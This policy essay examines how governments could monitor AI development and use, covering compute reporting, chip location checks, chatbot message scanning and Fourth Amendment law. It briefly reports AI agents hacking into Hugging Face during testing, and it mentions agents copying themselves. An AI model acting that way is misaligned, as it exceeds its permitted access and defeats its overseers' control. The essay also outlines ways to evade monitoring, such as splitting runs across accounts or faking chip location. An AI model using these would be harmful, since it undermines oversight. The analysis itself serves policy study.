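A customer's identity doesn't show how they are using rented chips. In workload classification, a provider uses billing records and basic technical data to work out whether the chips are training a large model. Heim and colleagues argue that providers could probably both classify a job and estimate how much compute it used without reading the customer's code or data.

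The compute estimate multiplies the number of chips by their average speed and the length of the rental. Chips rarely run at top speed, so this example assumes they average 40% of it. If a customer rents 30,000 chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), and each has a top speed of 10^15 calculations a second, the total is about 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP. That is just above the 10^26 threshold in the Future of Life Institute's product bill. A researcher who rented one such chip for the same period would use a thirty-thousandth as much.

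The 40% is the weak point in the estimate, because billed hours don't show how hard the chips worked. At 20%, the same order would come to about half the threshold. A provider could cautiously assume that every chip ran at full speed, but it would then report some customers who were well below the threshold.

Telling training apart from other work is harder. Egan and Heim suggest looking at the type of cluster, how its chips are networked and how long they run. In a large training run, thousands of closely connected chips typically work day and night for weeks, constantly exchanging data. Chips that answer chatbot users are busier when people are awake, and a small group of them can handle each request. A provider can see these patterns in its network traffic and electricity use.

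The cloud provider already has most of this information because it needs it for billing. If a regulator required reports above a threshold, the government would learn that a law-abiding developer was training something very large, when it had started and roughly how much it was spending. These facts reveal little about anyone's private life, but they are valuable business secrets. Several cloud providers build competing models, so a customer might reasonably want a rule against using the data for anything except billing and the required reports.

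The method also has serious limits. Heim and colleagues say that providers could develop ways to recognise large training runs, which doesn't mean reliable methods already exist. They also list evasion as an unsolved problem. Billing data can't show what a model is learning from or whether its developer has tested it for dangerous abilities. Checking either would currently require direct access to the customer's code and data.

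Training can also look like ordinary use. Developers now train models partly by having them produce many answers and rewarding the good ones, and models also produce answers for users. A developer could disguise a training run by making its computing activity less regular, though this would probably waste expensive computing time.

Developers could also avoid detection by splitting a large project among several accounts or providers. Bank customers split their transactions when banks had to report those above $10,000 in a day, and the United States made doing so to avoid the reports a crime. Providers could share information to detect split projects, but American competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other. Splitting one training run between distant data centres slows it down because the chips have to exchange so much data.

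For these reasons, a classification result better justifies asking a customer a question than cutting off their access. A large weather simulation, for example, might look suspicious until the customer explained it.

### Where is the chip?

In one method of location verification, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns. The signature shows which chip replied, and the time between sending the number and receiving the reply limits how far the chip can be from the server, because no signal travels faster than light.

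A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond and has to travel to the chip and back, so each millisecond of response time allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance. Suppose a company says its chip is in southern Malaysia, and a server in nearby Singapore gets a reply after 4 milliseconds. The chip must be within about 400 kilometres of the server. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

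A slow reply proves much less, because a chip that took 30 milliseconds to answer could be in Shenzhen or on a busy network in Malaysia. The inspector would have to try again, use a closer server or ask the owner. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so he can't make a distant chip look close unless he extracts its secret key and puts the key in a machine near the server. The check therefore depends on how well the chip resists tampering.

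The company running the server would collect the chip's identity, the response time and the date. It could report to the government only when a chip repeatedly failed the test. The checks would reveal little about an honest data centre, since the seller already has its address, but regular checks on a personal workstation could show when its owner moved to another region. A regulator could reduce this tracking by limiting the rule to data-centre chips, testing them once a month and keeping only a pass or fail.

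Location verification doesn't show who is using a chip. A company in Beijing can use a chip in Malaysia over the internet, a practice the November rule is meant to prevent.

Inspectors can also find missing chips with older methods, such as checking sales records and inspecting in person. In 2024, the Commerce Department suspected that someone was diverting chips through Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, and asked the chip maker Nvidia for its sales records. According to NPR, officials also inspected in person, and in 2025 the authorities began a criminal investigation. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Location checks could help inspectors decide which data centres to visit.

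A chip can answer timing requests that check its location without having a remote shutdown function. Lawmakers could connect the two, for instance by requiring a chip to stop working if it failed its location checks for 30 days, but a network fault could then disable a hospital's computers. Anyone who stole the codes for a shutdown system might also be able to disable many data centres at once. A person could therefore reasonably accept location checks but reject remote shutdown.

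Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking for advanced AI chips that companies send abroad. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for these chips, but Congress still had to pass the defence bill.

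Nvidia, which had earlier doubted that tracking would work, is already introducing it. On 30 November, days before its chief executive was due to testify in Congress, it announced an expanded export-control programme (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). Companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips will have to use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for American government audits. Such software may be easier to tamper with than a signed and timed reply, because whoever controls the computer may be able to alter the software's reports.

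### What happens when software flags a conversation?

Monitoring how people use an AI system usually starts with a classifier, a program that scores each message and reply for signs of a particular danger. If the score is high enough, the system can refuse to answer without any person reading the exchange. It can also send the conversation to a human reviewer, who may need to read earlier messages for context. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the account or pass the case to colleagues who decide whether to tell the police.

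Companies already do much of this. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had a way to find violent accounts and a threshold for referring them to the police.

This measure can expose far more about an innocent user than any of the others. A chemistry teacher might ask which household products are dangerous to mix, and in the same conversation mention her divorce or her son's illness. The software scans all of it, and if the question about chemicals triggers a flag, a stranger may read the rest. If the company then contacts the police, the police learn her name and that somebody considered her a possible threat.

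Companies can flag fewer people if their classifiers search for something narrow, such as detailed instructions for making a pathogen, rather than "violent content" in general. They can also hide a user's name from reviewers until the reviewers decide that the danger is real. But the software still has to scan every message, and these checks don't cover anyone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer.

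### Why most flags would be wrong

Even a very accurate classifier will mostly flag innocent people if dangerous users are rare. Suppose a chatbot has 1 billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning a mass attack. The classifier detects 99% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. These rates are invented, and real ones could be much worse.

The classifier would catch 990 of the 1,000 dangerous users. It would also wrongly flag 0.1% of the other 999,999,000 users, or about 1 million people, so only about one flag in 1,000 would be right. For half the flags to be right without further checks, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

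Companies could wait for a second signal, such as another flagged message in a later conversation, before acting. If one false alarm didn't make another more likely, this would clear nearly all the innocent people. But the same people tend to trigger false alarms repeatedly. A novelist writing about a terrorist, for example, will ask suspicious questions for months. The table therefore also shows what happens if a tenth of the innocent people flagged once are flagged again.

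Human review helps too. Suppose, again using invented rates, that reviewers recognise 95% of the dangerous users who reach them and clear 99% of the innocent ones.

| Procedure | Users whose conversations staff read | Dangerous users left | Innocent users left | Share of remaining flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | None | 990 | 1,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Two flags with independent errors | None | 980 | 1,000 | About 1 in 2 |
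| Two flags, with a tenth of innocent users flagged again | None | 980 | 100,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| One flag, then human review | 1,001,000 | 940 | 10,000 | About 1 in 12 |
| Two flags, with a tenth of innocent users flagged again, then human review | 101,000 | 931 | 1,000 | About 1 in 2 |

With a second signal and human review, the company could produce a list on which about half the people were dangerous. That might justify calling the police, but staff would have read the private conversations of about 100,000 innocent people to compile the list. Each extra check also misses some dangerous users, so the number missed rises from 10 of the 1,000 dangerous users with a single flag to 69 with the second signal and human review.

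Paying for the reviews would be easier than getting people to accept strangers reading flagged users' conversations. If each review took five minutes, about 40 full-time staff could check a million flagged users in a year. That estimate covers only one round of scanning. If the classifier wrongly flagged a different million people each month, it would affect about 12 million in a year.

The same classifier's flags would be correct much more often if the danger were more common. If 1 million of the billion users were at risk of suicide, it would flag 990,000 of them and about 999,000 others, so about half of its flags would be correct even before anyone reviewed them. A company's success in finding users in crisis is therefore poor evidence that it could find terrorists.

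How much evidence a company should need before acting also depends on how much a mistake could harm the user. If a chatbot wrongly refuses a student's question about bacteria, she loses a few minutes and nobody needs to identify her. The mistake could be traumatic or worse if it brings armed police to her home. A company could reasonably refuse to answer after one weak signal, but require several strong signals and a careful human review before reporting anyone.

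### Ways to collect less

Compute thresholds protect small users by exempting them. Under Egan and Heim's proposal, the Nairobi student would not have to prove who she was. Laws such as the EU's AI Act already apply compute thresholds to AI developers, but the Commerce Department's 2024 identity check would not have used one. Under a threshold, the provider would still have to count every customer's chip hours to see who was approaching the limit, but it already does that for billing. The main drawback is that a threshold misses dangerous models that need little compute. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some specialised models already raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons, and they leave those to other safeguards.

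A cloud provider could protect its customers' privacy by telling a regulator only how many of them had trained models above the threshold and how much compute they had used in total. This is easy with existing technology, and companies already publish totals on other subjects, such as how many government requests for data they receive. Totals would help a regulator follow the industry's growth, but not stop a particular training run. They also give little privacy when there are only two or three customers, since anyone who knows the industry could guess who they were.

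Cryptographic proofs might let a regulator check one fact about a customer without learning anything else. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer might use one to prove that a training run stayed below the compute threshold, or that it had tested the model in a required way, without handing over the model or its training data.

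Proofs about large AI training runs are still at the research stage. Producing one can take far more computing work than the original task, which would be extremely expensive for a run that already costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A proof about one run also can't rule out that the developer is secretly carrying out another elsewhere.

Confidential computing is closer to practical use, and some cloud providers already sell it. It isolates a customer's work inside the chip so that even the provider can't read it. The hardware can also produce a signed statement about which program it ran. Heim and colleagues think that, with more research, customers could use this to prove detailed facts about their models, such as what data they trained them on. The regulator would have to trust the chip maker, and a flaw in the hardware could make the statements worthless. Without such statements, confidential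 computing makes enforcement harder, because it also hides criminals' work from the provider.

Deletion periods limit how much a later leak or a curious official could expose, and deletion is technically routine. The 2024 proposal would require providers to keep records for *at least* two years after an account closed or was last active, so that investigators have something to search, but it wouldn't require providers ever to delete them. A privacy rule would set a maximum instead, as New Jersey's chatbot bill does. The Bureau of Industry and Security did ask whether it should require secure deletion for accounts that belonged only to Americans. Early deletion could hinder investigations, because an attack may take years to plan and investigators may want the records only afterwards.

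A company could delete unflagged conversations within days and keep flagged ones longer. This would protect most users, but it would also give the company a permanent reason to scan every conversation before deleting it. In the earlier example, the company would also keep the flagged conversations of about a million innocent people.

Warrants limit when the state can get information from a company. The police must first convince a judge that they have good reason to suspect a crime, and the warrant specifies what they may search. Police already use warrants to obtain account records, though the law doesn't require one for every kind of data. A legislature could require companies to keep customer records and investigators to get a warrant before seeing them. Getting a warrant takes time, so most such laws would need an exception for emergencies.

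A warrant is most useful once there is a suspect. It can't help the police find an attacker whom nobody suspects yet, and finding such attackers is the main reason for scanning conversations. It also doesn't limit what the company reads before it contacts the police. If the company scans every user's messages and volunteers the suspicious ones, a judge becomes involved only after that scan.

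## Does preventing catastrophe require watching everyone?

Preventing catastrophe probably doesn't require watching everyone for now. A government would need to do that only if ordinary people could cause mass death with tools they already had, and if nobody could restrict those tools or defend against the attack. Today only a few companies can build the most capable AI models, so a government that fears those models can watch the companies instead. That option may not last, because models with the same abilities get cheaper to build every year, and anyone can copy a model once its developer has released it.

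### Bostrom's urn of inventions

In 2019, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case that preventing catastrophe might require mass surveillance. His argument rests on what he calls the vulnerable world hypothesis. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been good for humanity or a mixture of good and bad. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

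Bostrom illustrates a black ball by imagining that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Humanity was lucky that a real bomb needs several kilograms of fissile material, such as enriched uranium, which is so hard to produce that governments can guard it. If the easy bomb had worked, governments would have had to catch the bomb-makers, because they could not have confiscated all the world's glass and metal.

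Bostrom thinks the world is badly prepared for that. He calls its present state the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which governments can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law in secret, and no international body can reliably make governments cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. According to the hypothesis, at some level of technology this condition makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade.

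Punishment would not deter the few people who want to cause destruction whatever happens to them, and halving their number would help little if one person could cause a catastrophe. Bostrom concludes that if a bomb were easy to make, states would need "preventive policing" that could stop almost every attempt before it succeeds. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive, and officers review anything suspicious and can send the police. He calculates that such a system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

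Bostrom does not recommend building it. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He argues only that the possibility that it is true gives governments one reason to strengthen surveillance, which other reasons may outweigh. His critics sometimes miss this. After a commenter objected to how *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* described Bostrom's position, the essay's writer admitted to some sloppy language and agreed that Bostrom had not made an all-things-considered case.

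Bostrom also says that watching citizens would do much less about other dangers, such as two nuclear powers that are each tempted to strike first. But he doubts that governments can safely wait for a clear threat, because nobody can build a reliable surveillance system in the days after someone publishes instructions for mass killing. A government might therefore build one in advance and leave it mostly switched off, though he accepts that this would also be dangerous.

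### If one person in a million would do it

The argument depends on how many people can cause a catastrophe. If N people can, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999999^N. The table also shows what happens if the police stop most attempts.

| People able to cause a catastrophe | Yearly chance with no policing | If police stop 90% of attempts | If police stop 99.9% |
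|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 63% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10 million | Nearly 100% | 63% | 1% |

Keeping the number of capable people at 1,000 reduces the risk as much as letting it grow to a million and stopping 99.9% of attempts. Real monitoring is unlikely to be that good. In the earlier chatbot example, two flags and a human review caught 931 of 1,000 dangerous users. At that rate, with a million capable people, the chance of catastrophe would still be nearly 7% every year.

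The one-in-a-million figure is invented. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment, but nobody can measure this, and many such people would lack the patience or skill. The formula makes three other assumptions:

- People act independently. In reality, ten conspirators may make one attempt between them, which lowers the chance of at least one attack. A widely reported attack may also inspire imitators, which raises everyone else's odds.
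- Everyone has the same odds. Unequal odds hardly change the result if the average stays the same, but the average could change as the ability spreads. The first thousand people might be trained biologists whose colleagues would notice something odd, while the next million might be strangers working alone.
- There is no defence. Vaccines, air filters and checks on laboratory orders would each make an attempt less likely to succeed, however many people tried.

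It is also uncertain whether N is growing. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable to individuals and warns against relying too heavily on governance to prevent it.

### How long would a compute threshold hold?

A compute threshold is one way to keep N small. If only a training run above 10^26 FLOP can produce a dangerous model, few companies can make one, and a regulator can watch those few. But better algorithms and training data keep reducing the compute needed to reach the same performance. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need 10^26 ÷ g^3 FLOP in three years.

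Estimates of g vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly 2 to 6, based on a 2024 study. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses about 3, also from 2024 research. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), guesses about 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The highest serious estimate is about 60, from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which is based on the models that reached each level of performance with the least compute.

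The chip numbers below scale down the earlier example, in which 30,000 rented chips took 100 days to use about 10^26 FLOP.

| Yearly efficiency gain | FLOP needed after three years | Chips needed for 100 days | Source of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.25 × 10^25 | 3,750 | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
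| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | 140 | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end |
| 10 times | 10^23 | 30 | Epoch AI, best guess |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10^20 | Less than 1 | MIRI |

Chips are also getting cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, that would cut the cost of a $100 million training run to about $1.7 million in three years.

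All of these rates are very uncertain. Ho found published estimates and error bars ranging from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and researchers have to fit trends to a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that one such method, used carelessly, could produce an estimated yearly gain of 5^12, or about 240 million times.

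Small groups may also benefit less than the table suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the most important algorithmic improvements help large training runs far more than small ones. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, but at 10^16 FLOP the gain could be only about 20-fold. If that pattern continues at larger scales, a dangerous training run would get harder to shrink as it got smaller. But the experiments used far less compute than any run in the table, so the pattern may not hold for those runs.

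A regulator could keep lowering the threshold to cover the same capability. At a threefold yearly gain, it would have to start watching customers who rent about 1,100 chips, and a few years later those who rent a few dozen. A rule that at first covered a handful of large laboratories would eventually cover start-ups and university departments. In this way, an infrastructure-level measure can drift towards mass surveillance without anyone proposing it.

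A fixed threshold would still be useful as a warning. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If that continued, the leading companies would be using 125 times today's amount in three years, and new dangers would probably appear first in their models. Regulators could then learn of a dangerous ability before small groups had it, even if they couldn't keep it from them forever. The value of the warning would depend on how governments used the extra time.

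### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want governments to use that time on defences. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they acknowledge that governments could monitor powerful AI if only a handful of actors controlled it. But they don't think governments can keep the number that small, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, rich states can easily afford the cost, and inspecting data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper. They also consider restriction brittle, since a single leaked model could defeat it if nobody had prepared other defences.

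Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means reducing both the chance that a shock causes harm and the severity of the harm. A shock might be the theft of a model or a sudden increase in attackers' capabilities. Many of the defences belong at the point of attack. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from phishing, but an email filter can flag a suspicious message regardless of who wrote it. For biological weapons, they would concentrate on the materials and equipment that an attacker needs regardless of what he has learned from a chatbot.

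*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable abilities justify extraordinary measures such as stopping companies from selling dangerous products. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the models people can freely download or use are at most a few months behind the best. A government determined to keep dangerous abilities scarce would therefore have to go much further than chip controls, by licensing each model and restricting open releases. They expect the government's demands to keep growing as the technology spreads.

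A few months could still be valuable. A software company can fix a serious flaw in that time if someone tells it where to look, although a small hospital may take far longer to install the fix. The case for resilience is weakest against a new pathogen, which could spread around the world before anyone had made enough vaccine. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access may help in the short run and that governments have done little to build resilience. A country that chose resilience over restricting access, but didn't fund it, would have neither form of protection.

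Both sides can claim to be protecting people from a surveillance state. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that controls on a few developers will spread to everyone as models get cheaper. A supporter of restriction could answer that once a dangerous model is on a million private computers, watching those computers is the only control left. The better-founded fear depends on whether defences improve faster than dangerous models get cheaper, and the answer is probably different for software and disease.

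Resilience also involves some surveillance. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA has to know who its customers are and what they are making. But it watches people who buy DNA, and they are a much smaller group than people who ask a chatbot about biology. Bostrom suggests similar first steps, including stricter identity checks by biotechnology suppliers and background checks for staff in certain laboratories, so he and his opponents are much closer on what to do next than his tag with cameras implies.

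### Surveillance could make tyranny permanent

A system that could find every lone bomb-maker could also find everyone planning a strike, a protest or a coup. Many tyrannies have ended because their subjects organised in secret or because officials turned against the ruler. A ruler who could watch every conversation might prevent both, and a world government would have no foreign enemies to defeat it. Such a regime might last for centuries, so some people consider it a catastrophe in its own right.

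Bostrom acknowledges that better social control could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. He also quotes a critic who imagines cameras in every home that officials may switch on only with a warrant. Officials might obey the law for years, but the cameras would still be there when someone worse took power, so even a system that is mostly switched off carries this risk.

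Under the earlier assumptions, whether surveillance might be worth its risks depends on how many people can cause a catastrophe. If 1,000 people can, the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% each year, or about 10% over a century. Surveillance that stops 90% of attempts would cut the risk over a century to about 1%. But if surveillance also creates a 0.1% yearly chance of permanent tyranny, that adds a risk of about 10% over the same century, roughly equal to the risk of catastrophe without surveillance. If a million people can cause a catastrophe, surveillance would look far more attractive because it would cut the yearly chance from 63% to 9.5%, although a catastrophe would still probably happen within ten years.

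The 0.1% chance of tyranny is as invented as the other rates, and it would surely be much higher in countries where courts and elections are already weak. Surveillance might also lose some of its benefit by making more people want to destroy the system.

Bostrom replies that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in panic after an attack. Its designers could require several independent bodies to agree before anyone used it, and hide information that officials didn't need. This is a reasonable argument for planning safeguards early but a weak one for building the system early, because a future government could remove the safeguards much more quickly than it could build the cameras.

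Controlling a few AI developers exposes far fewer people to surveillance than monitoring everyone, because a government that inspects five laboratories doesn't learn who attends opposition meetings. But it can also concentrate power, which Narayanan and Kapoor list among the drawbacks of restriction. Whoever decides which companies may build the strongest AI could favour allies or keep the best systems for the state. This is a strong reason to have independent courts and legislators supervise the regulator.

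### Where would monitoring users help?

When a developer loses control of a model during testing, no customer is involved. The OpenAI agents that hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested, so scanning every ChatGPT conversation would have revealed nothing about them. Independent testing, secure test environments and a duty to report incidents address this risk directly, and better computer security at other companies limits the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic loss of control as speculative, partly because organisations give a system important work only after it has proved reliable at less critical tasks. The agents in the July incident did their damage before anyone had trusted them with such work, although the damage was not catastrophic.

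After deployment, a developer can also watch what its agents do, for instance whether one tries to copy itself or enter another company's network. This mainly monitors the software, although the logs may contain a customer's documents.

Preventing theft of a model is mostly a matter of security at the developer, which can lock down the model's files, limit who may open them and watch for unusually large transfers. Some of this means surveillance of employees, who are few and know about it. A thief who has the model can run it on his own machines, where the developer can't monitor it. Identity checks on cloud customers might catch him if he needed to rent many chips.

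Watching accounts could help in one related case, when someone tries to copy a hosted model through distillation. Ho describes this technique, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the output of a stronger one. In an early example, the smaller model kept 97% of the larger one's capabilities at about 3% of the training compute. Someone copying a hosted model this way might send it millions of questions. The company could look for accounts that send enormous numbers of requests without reading what ordinary customers write, though a copier could spread the work over many accounts.

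Monitoring users addresses the main danger only when that danger is misuse of a hosted model, one that runs on the company's own computers. Even then, a patient attacker can split his project into questions that each look innocent. To judge his intentions, the company would need more context, such as his search history or other private data. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that giving AI systems access to such data makes them less safe, because it creates more private data for an attacker to steal.

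The benefit also lasts only while the hosted model is much more useful to an attacker than one he can download. During that time, a company could remove the most dangerous abilities from ordinary accounts and offer them only to laboratories it has checked, which would be less intrusive than scanning everyone. It would then have perhaps a few thousand customers to watch closely instead of a billion, and the teacher who asks about household chemicals could keep her conversation private.

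If a developer releases a dangerous model openly, monitoring by chatbot companies is almost useless against the people who download it. Compute controls also do little if the model runs on a few ordinary chips. Before the release, an inspector can test the model and a regulator can block its release. Afterwards, the remaining options are making society more resilient or surveilling private computers and homes.

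Bostrom's argument is therefore strongest for open models, but even there it needs further conditions. A supplier can still catch an attacker who must order DNA or buy rare equipment, and an attacker who targets computers may find that the owner has fixed the flaw. Watching everyone would be the last protection left only if an attacker needed nothing beyond the model and ordinary household goods, and no defence could arrive in time. A regulator who thought a model might create that situation would have a much stronger case for stopping its release than for watching everyone.

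## What do constitutional and privacy law allow?

American law lets the government inspect an AI developer or collect totals from a cloud provider's billing records fairly easily, but the government usually needs a warrant to read a customer's encrypted files or private chats. Most of these limits come from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". The amendment restrains only the government, so a chatbot company can scan its users' messages without a warrant unless it is acting for the government.

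### What counts as a search?

A court first asks whether the government carried out a search. It did if it physically intruded on someone's property to get information or violated an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. The second test comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which federal agents listened to a man's calls from a public telephone booth. If there was a search, the court asks whether it was reasonable. Police looking for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant, except in an emergency, and a judge can issue one only if there is a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence.

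The Fourth Amendment often doesn't protect information that someone has given to a company. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, because he had taken the risk that the bank would pass them on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials. Applied strictly, this "third-party doctrine" would remove Fourth Amendment protection from almost everything people store online, including their conversations with chatbots.

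The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), where police had obtained seven days of a robbery suspect's phone-location records without a warrant. It ruled that this was a search because the records reveal far more than a list of phone numbers does, and because people don't really choose to share them, since taking part in modern life requires a phone.

In June 2026, the Supreme Court extended that protection to much smaller amounts of data in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union, police got a warrant for Google's records of phones within 150 metres of it during the hour around the robbery. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users, then more data on nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to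 switch the tracking on. The Court rejected both arguments. It reasoned that almost everything people do on a smartphone takes some deliberate act, so they don't give up their privacy by using an app in the ordinary way. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

The opinion compared location records to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. That suggests chats would get similar protection. But the ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group, points out that the comparison was dicta, meaning that the decision didn't depend on it and lower courts needn't follow it. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result for other reasons, asked whether the majority meant to give the third-party doctrine "a quiet burial". The majority did not overrule *Miller* or *Smith*, so it still doesn't count as a search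 when the government gets bank records or dialled numbers.

### Inspections without an ordinary warrant

Courts treat regulatory inspections, also called administrative searches, more leniently than criminal searches because a restaurant inspector, for example, doesn't suspect the cook of a crime. An agency can get a warrant for an inspection by showing that it is following a reasonable inspection plan, even without evidence that the business has broken a rule.

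A business must usually have a chance to object before it hands records to the government. Los Angeles used to let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, and hotel operators who refused faced jail. The Supreme Court struck down the rule 5–4 in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) because hotels couldn't have a demand reviewed before they complied, as Inside Privacy's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Ordinance Authorizing Warrantless Searches of Hotel Records* explains.

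In "closely regulated" industries, however, inspectors may arrive unannounced and without a warrant. Under *New York v. Burger* (1987), a junkyard case, the government must have a substantial interest and show that warrantless inspections are necessary. The law must also limit the inspections tightly enough to substitute for a warrant. In *Patel*, the Court said it had recognized only four such industries in 45 years and refused to add hotels, according to Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases*.

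Another exception covers "special needs" beyond ordinary law enforcement. For instance, the Court has let schools test athletes for drugs without suspecting any of them. But in 2001 it ruled against a public hospital that tested pregnant patients for cocaine and gave the results to the police. A law that made chatbot companies scan messages and report users to the police would look more like the hospital's programme. The government could reply that it wanted to stop an attack, since the Court has suggested that police could set up a roadblock to prevent an imminent act of terrorism. But that argument is much harder to make for a scan that runs every day, when no particular attack is expected.

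### Testing a developer's model

If Congress required developers to let government evaluators test each new model, only the developers would have much to object to, since such tests don't involve customers' messages.

The company's offices and computers still have Fourth Amendment protection. The government could argue that AI is a closely regulated industry, but AI has no long history of regulation. The lack of such a history counted against the government in *Johnson v. Smith*, a Kansas case about training kennels (summarised by the Animal Legal & Historical Center). A law would be legally safer if it let the company ask a judge to review a demand before facing any penalty. Congress could also make passing the test a condition of releasing the model, so inspectors would rarely need to enter by force.

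The legal risk grows if inspectors also want customers' data. Hans (2018) warned in *Curing Administrative Search Decay* that governments were collecting more data on individuals than ever from companies such as Uber and Airbnb, "under the guise of regulatory oversight". An AI regulator that demanded a sample of real conversations would do the same, and the users might never find out.

### Reporting a customer's compute

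When a cloud provider reports a customer's total compute, it discloses information about the customer rather than itself. Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring*, a student note in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, that the customer still has a weak claim. Lu compares compute purchases and usage logs to the phone numbers in *Smith*, because the provider already records them for its own business and they don't show the content of the customer's work. *Chatrie* came after Lu's note but probably doesn't change this conclusion, since a compute total can't show where anyone went or what they wrote.

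Routine compute reporting may therefore be easier to defend in court than a surprise inspection of a developer. It becomes much harder to defend if the government also asks what the compute is for.

The provider also has rights. A know-your-customer file resembles a hotel's guest register, so an agency that could demand one on the spot and fine a provider for refusing would have the same legal problem that Los Angeles had with hotels. The First Amendment also limits what the government can make companies say. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), it can require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is justified and not too burdensome. Lu thinks a rule to report a customer's name, payment details and compute would pass this test. But the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would also have made providers judge whether a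 model could help with cyberattacks. Lu expects courts to be stricter about that requirement because the judgment is partly an opinion and might require inspecting the customer's data.

A case about lobster boats may show how courts would treat location checks on chips. Maine requires federally permitted lobster boats to carry GPS trackers that run whenever the boat is in the water. In November 2025, a federal appeals court upheld the rule as an administrative search of a closely regulated industry, according to Casemine, a legal research site. Two think tanks object. The Manhattan Institute's *Thompson v. Wilson* argues that the Supreme Court's *Burger* decision allows "warrantless inspections, not warrantless surveillance", and the Cato Institute's *Thompson v. Wilson* warns of constant tracking in every closely regulated industry. The lobstermen have a stronger privacy claim than a data-centre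 owner would, because tracking a boat also reveals where its captain went, while locating a chip in a rack doesn't reveal anyone's movements.

### Opening encrypted work

To find out what a customer is training, the government would need to see the customer's code or data. But the largest cloud providers let customers encrypt their data and keep the keys, and confidential computing can hide the code and data while the program runs.

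Lu argues that these customers have a reasonable expectation of privacy. Encrypting a file, like locking a briefcase, shows that the owner wants to keep it private, and at least one court has compared encrypted files to opaque containers. The law professor Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in code or a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment has not historically protected. His critics answer that people can learn a language but can't guess a modern encryption key. Lu adds that the Supreme Court has since given digital data more protection because there is so much of it and it reveals so much. The remark about stored documents in *Chatrie* strengthens that argument.

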